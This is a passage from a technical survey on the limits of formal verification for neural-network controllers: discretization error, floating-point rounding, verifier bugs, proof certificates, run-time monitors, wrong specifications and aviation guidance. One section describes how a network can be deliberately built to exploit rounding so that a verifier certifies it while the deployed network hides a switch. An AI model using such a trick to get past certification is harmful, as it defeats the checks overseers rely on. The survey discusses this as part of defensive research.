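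Nearly all of this progress came from an argument that does not involve the network. The policy can brake or do nothing but cannot accelerate, and drag slows the car even without braking. If drag alone would stop the car in time, the cell is safe under any policy. This argument settled 1,105 cells, taking microseconds for each. CLIPPER's analysis of the network added only 11 more, although the image-based experiments took 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues expect that the remaining cells will require splits on the policy's units, which CLIPPER supports but has not yet selected in any test.

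## What a proof about the model leaves uncovered

A machine can fail even when a verifier has correctly proved that its control loop is safe. The real plant, its computer's arithmetic and the disturbances may all differ from the model, and the proved property may not be the one that matters. Each of these gaps has remedies, but they usually weaken the proof or lengthen the calculation.

### Time steps

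OVERT models the plant in discrete time steps, while a real machine moves continuously. Euler's method, the usual way to convert between the two, introduces an error at every step. For example, if a plant follows dx/dt = x and starts at 1, its state after one unit of time is 2.718. Ten Euler steps of 0.1 each multiply the state by 1.1, which gives 2.594. A proof that x stays below 2.6 during that time would be correct for the model, but the real plant would exceed the bound.

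The pendulum has the same problem. Under the illustrative policy u = −0.4 − x₂, the motor and gravity together accelerate the rod back towards the vertical at 1.3 to 3.1 radians per second squared. In a tenth of a second, this moves the rod about 0.007 to 0.016 radians. Euler's method omits this movement because it calculates the new angle from the velocity at the start of the step. OVERT's constraints reproduce the model's angle exactly in that step, so the entire error in the angle comes from the model.

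A verifier can allow for this by adding an error term to every step. For dx/dt = x, the calculation could go as follows:

1. Guess that the state stays between x and 1.12x during the step, where x is its value at the start.
2. Check the guess. The rate of change is at most 1.12x, so the state grows by at most 0.112x in 0.1 units of time, which is less than the 0.12x allowed.
3. Bound the error. By Taylor's theorem, it is half the squared step length times the second derivative at some moment in the step. Here the second derivative equals the state, so the error lies between 0.005x and 0.0056x.

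The new model is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + d, where d can take any value in that range. After ten steps, it puts x between 2.714 and 2.729, a range that contains the true value. The verifier can no longer prove the false claim, but it can prove that x ends below 2.73.

The error term widens the reachable set. Halving the step length cuts the error per step to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, and in OVERT every step adds another copy of the policy to the integer program.

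This correction covers the plant only at the end of each step. A car traveling at 30 meters per second moves 3 meters in a 0.1-second step, so the model could miss a collision with an obstacle 2 meters long. Continuous-time tools such as CORA also enclose the states between steps. They don't require a separate correction for Euler's method, but they have to enclose the solution of a differential equation, which adds computation and approximation error.

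### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds nearly every result. OVERT widens its bounds on the plant to allow for rounding in its own calculations, but this does not cover rounding by the computer that runs the policy.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that contradict a verifier's claims. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and two small image classifiers. The verifier had to prove that no small change to an image alters its label. For each image, they proceeded in three steps:

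1. They darkened the image until the verifier only just claimed that the label was safe.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different label.
3. They made random changes of about two ten-millionths to the pixels until the running network gave the wrong label.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two standard collections, with five programs that run the same network but do the arithmetic differently:

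| How the network's convolutions were calculated | False claims exposed, MNIST digits | False claims exposed, CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Processor, default method | 3 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

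The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them with the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately. These figures do not measure how often a verifier is wrong in ordinary use, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would accept. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, proved 29 of the 32 original digits safe but none of the darkened ones. The looser bounds left a margin that happened to cover the rounding errors.

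A malicious designer can cause much larger errors. In double-precision arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding loses the 2020 in the first addition, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with a unit that adds a huge number ω, subtracts it and adds 1. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the verifier's solver adds it earlier, the result is 0, and the verifier misses an entire class of outputs.

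Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 versions of this network with three different solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time. A weight of 10¹⁶ or more would look suspicious, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, the weights average only about 2, and the attack still nearly always worked. Such a network can serve as a hidden switch inside a larger one, which matters if an authority certifies networks from suppliers it does not trust. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

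Jia and Rinard discuss several remedies:

- Proving the property with a small safety margin is easy, but by itself guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify rounding errors.
- Exact arithmetic in the verifier is slow, and the result applies only if the deployed network also calculates exactly.
- Conservative rounding, in which the verifier rounds every bound outwards, takes less computation. However, the proof then depends on how the deployed program calculates, and switching to the Winograd method or to lower-precision hardware can invalidate it.
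- Quantization restricts weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the resulting products are far enough apart, rounding to the nearest permitted value removes the error completely. The cost is a coarser network, and researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

A verifier that makes no numerical errors of its own can still be wrong about the deployed network. An attacker can design a network that has the proved property in exact arithmetic but behaves differently in a particular deployment environment.

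The yearly competition for network verifiers also had to deal with rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly. Ladner and colleagues point out that this could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input set. If its output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers do not use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

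### Bugs in the verifier

A verification method can be sound in theory while the program that implements it contains an error. Comparing tools often fails to reveal the error, because on a hard problem all the other tools may be unable to find a counterexample.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with known violations for *SoundnessBench*. They trained each network to give the wrong label at chosen points and the right label everywhere else nearby, so that the usual search methods would miss those points. This produced 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples.

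The well-known tools α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou reported some of these false properties as proved. The first two gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. Both rely on the same software library, which computed bounds as if neighboring patches never overlapped. When they did overlap, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. The library's developers corrected it after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected that the error came from its connection to the solver Gurobi, but did not find the exact cause.

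α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake for the same reason, so agreement between tools does not guarantee that a proof is correct. No tool gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks, the kind that most control policies in the earlier sections use. That is reassuring, but the test included only four such networks.

Verification tools still produce errors. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN and CORA each gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an unfinished new tool, gave 955.

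### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier could also output a proof that a much simpler program can check, so that users would have to trust only the checker. Logic solvers already do this. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) explains that in one common proof format, every step lists the earlier statements it follows from, in the order to apply them. The checker never has to search, so it can be small enough for researchers to verify it.

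The two-ReLU network from the earlier section shows what such a proof could look like for a neural network. It has a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(2x − 1) and y = a − b, and the claim is that y never exceeds 0.6. The proof has two cases:

- If a is inactive, then a = 0. Since b ≥ 0, y is at most 0.
- If a is active, then a = x. Half of b ≥ 0 plus half of b ≥ 2x − 1 gives b ≥ x − 0.5, so y = x − b is at most 0.5.

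The verifier had to find the right split and multipliers, here one half and one half. The checker only has to add the inequalities and confirm that the two cases cover every input.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how a version of Marabou records its proofs as a tree of cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the proofs can take up a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to shrink proofs by removing intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need, which made them about ten times smaller on several benchmarks.

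Zhou and colleagues note that proof production works only with the verifier it was built for. A checker cannot detect an error made before the proof begins. If the verifier translates a pooling layer into the wrong constraints and the checker receives those constraints, the proof will pass. The checker also does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

### Disturbances and run-time monitors

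The plant's equations leave out wind, worn parts and uneven loads. A common remedy is to add a disturbance d, making the plant dx/dt = f(x, u, d), and require safety for every d in a set D. Lin and colleagues let d change at every moment in the most harmful way possible. The error term for Euler's method is a disturbance of the same kind.

In an integer program like OVERT's, a bounded disturbance added to a sum introduces one continuous variable per step and no zero-or-one variables, so it need not add much computation. The main drawback is a weaker guarantee. The shrinking loop x′ = 0.5x, starting in [−1, 1], is within 0.1 of zero after four steps. With a disturbance d of up to 0.1 per step, the loop becomes x′ = 0.5x + d. If d is always 0.1, a state that starts at 0.2 stays there, so no verifier can prove that every trajectory comes within 0.1 of zero, however many steps it allows.

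Choosing D is difficult because nobody knows in advance exactly which errors a machine will encounter. Lin and colleagues point out that error limits can always be made wide enough to contain every error that occurs in operation, but that wider limits make the analysis more conservative.

A run-time monitor can detect some of these cases by comparing each measured state with the model's prediction. Suppose the shrinking loop is at 0.4, so the model predicts 0.2, plus or minus 0.1. If the next measurement is 0.35, the disturbance was 0.15, which is larger than the 0.1 the proof assumed. The monitor can also check whether each state lies in the reachable set computed for that step. When a check fails, it can switch to a simpler backup controller or stop the machine.

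The monitor raises the alarm only after the assumption has failed, so the backup controller must be able to recover from the state the machine is in by then. Braking to a stop works for a taxiing aircraft but not for one in flight. The monitor also depends on sensors, so in the racing-car trials, a monitor that used the same faulty laser readings as the policy could have made the same mistake.

### Proving the wrong property

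Manganaris and colleagues note that making a system behave "as desired" is a highly ambiguous aim, so engineers have to state what they want in a precise language. A common choice is linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For example, "always (busy implies not in the room)" means that a robot never enters a conference room while people are using it.

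Manganaris and colleagues use this rule as an example but print it without the brackets, which changes its meaning. By the usual convention, "always" then applies only to "busy", so the formula means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the start. A robot that walked into a meeting could satisfy that formula, and a verifier would correctly report that it does.

Other errors come from the choice of requirement. OVERT's pendulum and TORA properties, for example, are too easy to satisfy. By contrast, the Reluplex paper describes nearly all the violations found in the aircraft networks as acceptable, which suggests that the violated property was too strict.

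One simple check is to run the verifier on a deliberately useless policy. If the property still holds, it is easy to satisfy, and proving it for the real policy shows little. Another check is to measure the margin by which the policy meets the requirement. Signal temporal logic, an extension of temporal logic to continuous quantities, assigns each trajectory a number that measures how far it is from violating the requirement. If a pendulum's angle has to stay between 0 and 1 radians and actually ranges from 0.2 to 0.97, the margin is 0.03, so a modeling error of 0.02 in the angle would not change the verdict. Neither check can reveal a requirement that is missing from the specification.

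### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described the evidence it expects in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. The paper covers systems that assist a person (level 1) or work together with one (level 2). It does not cover more autonomous systems or reinforcement learning, which was used to train several of the policies in the earlier sections.

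EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and verify that the trained network is stable and robust. They must then verify the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, which addresses the gap between an exact network and a deployed one. Formal methods are one way to provide part of this evidence, alongside testing and analysis of the data.

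EASA and the aircraft systems manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined that option in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), using the example of a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. This is a much easier case than a flight controller because the problem is open-loop and a wrong answer affects maintenance instead of directly steering the aircraft.

In November 2025, EASA began consulting on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which build on the concept paper. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favors starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that continue to learn in operation. This distinction matters for formal proofs because a proof about one set of weights does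 not apply after the weights change.

### Could such proofs cover far larger AI systems?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. These correspond to the plant, the property and the verifier in this field. The proof can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

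Advocates of formal verification argue for it partly because testing has limits. They also expect AI to help write the models and find the proofs. A separate program could check each proof, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that a proof concerns symbols and can guarantee something about the physical world only to the extent that the model matches it. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, depend on biology and human behavior that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions. A computer can easily check a proof, but someone has to physically inspect a real machine to confirm that it matches the proof's assumptions.

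If AI systems become good at finding proofs, small verified checkers will let people use the results safely. But Dickson's main objection is about the model, and checking a proof doesn't show whether the model is accurate.

Experience with control loops supports his concern. Julian and Kochenderfer's aircraft proofs required strict assumptions about pilots and intruders, and verified racing cars crashed because of reflections that were missing from the model. Those systems had only a few state variables and well-understood physics. The work also supports a narrower version of the proposal, since proofs were informative where people could state and check the assumptions.

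A verifier could check each plan that an AI system produces before anyone carries it out, so the proof would not have to cover every weight of a large network. The verifier would still need a world model. Engineers might be able to write one for a robot arm in a closed cell, but a model for a system that advises millions of people would have to include everything those people might do with the advice and still be specific enough to rule out harm.
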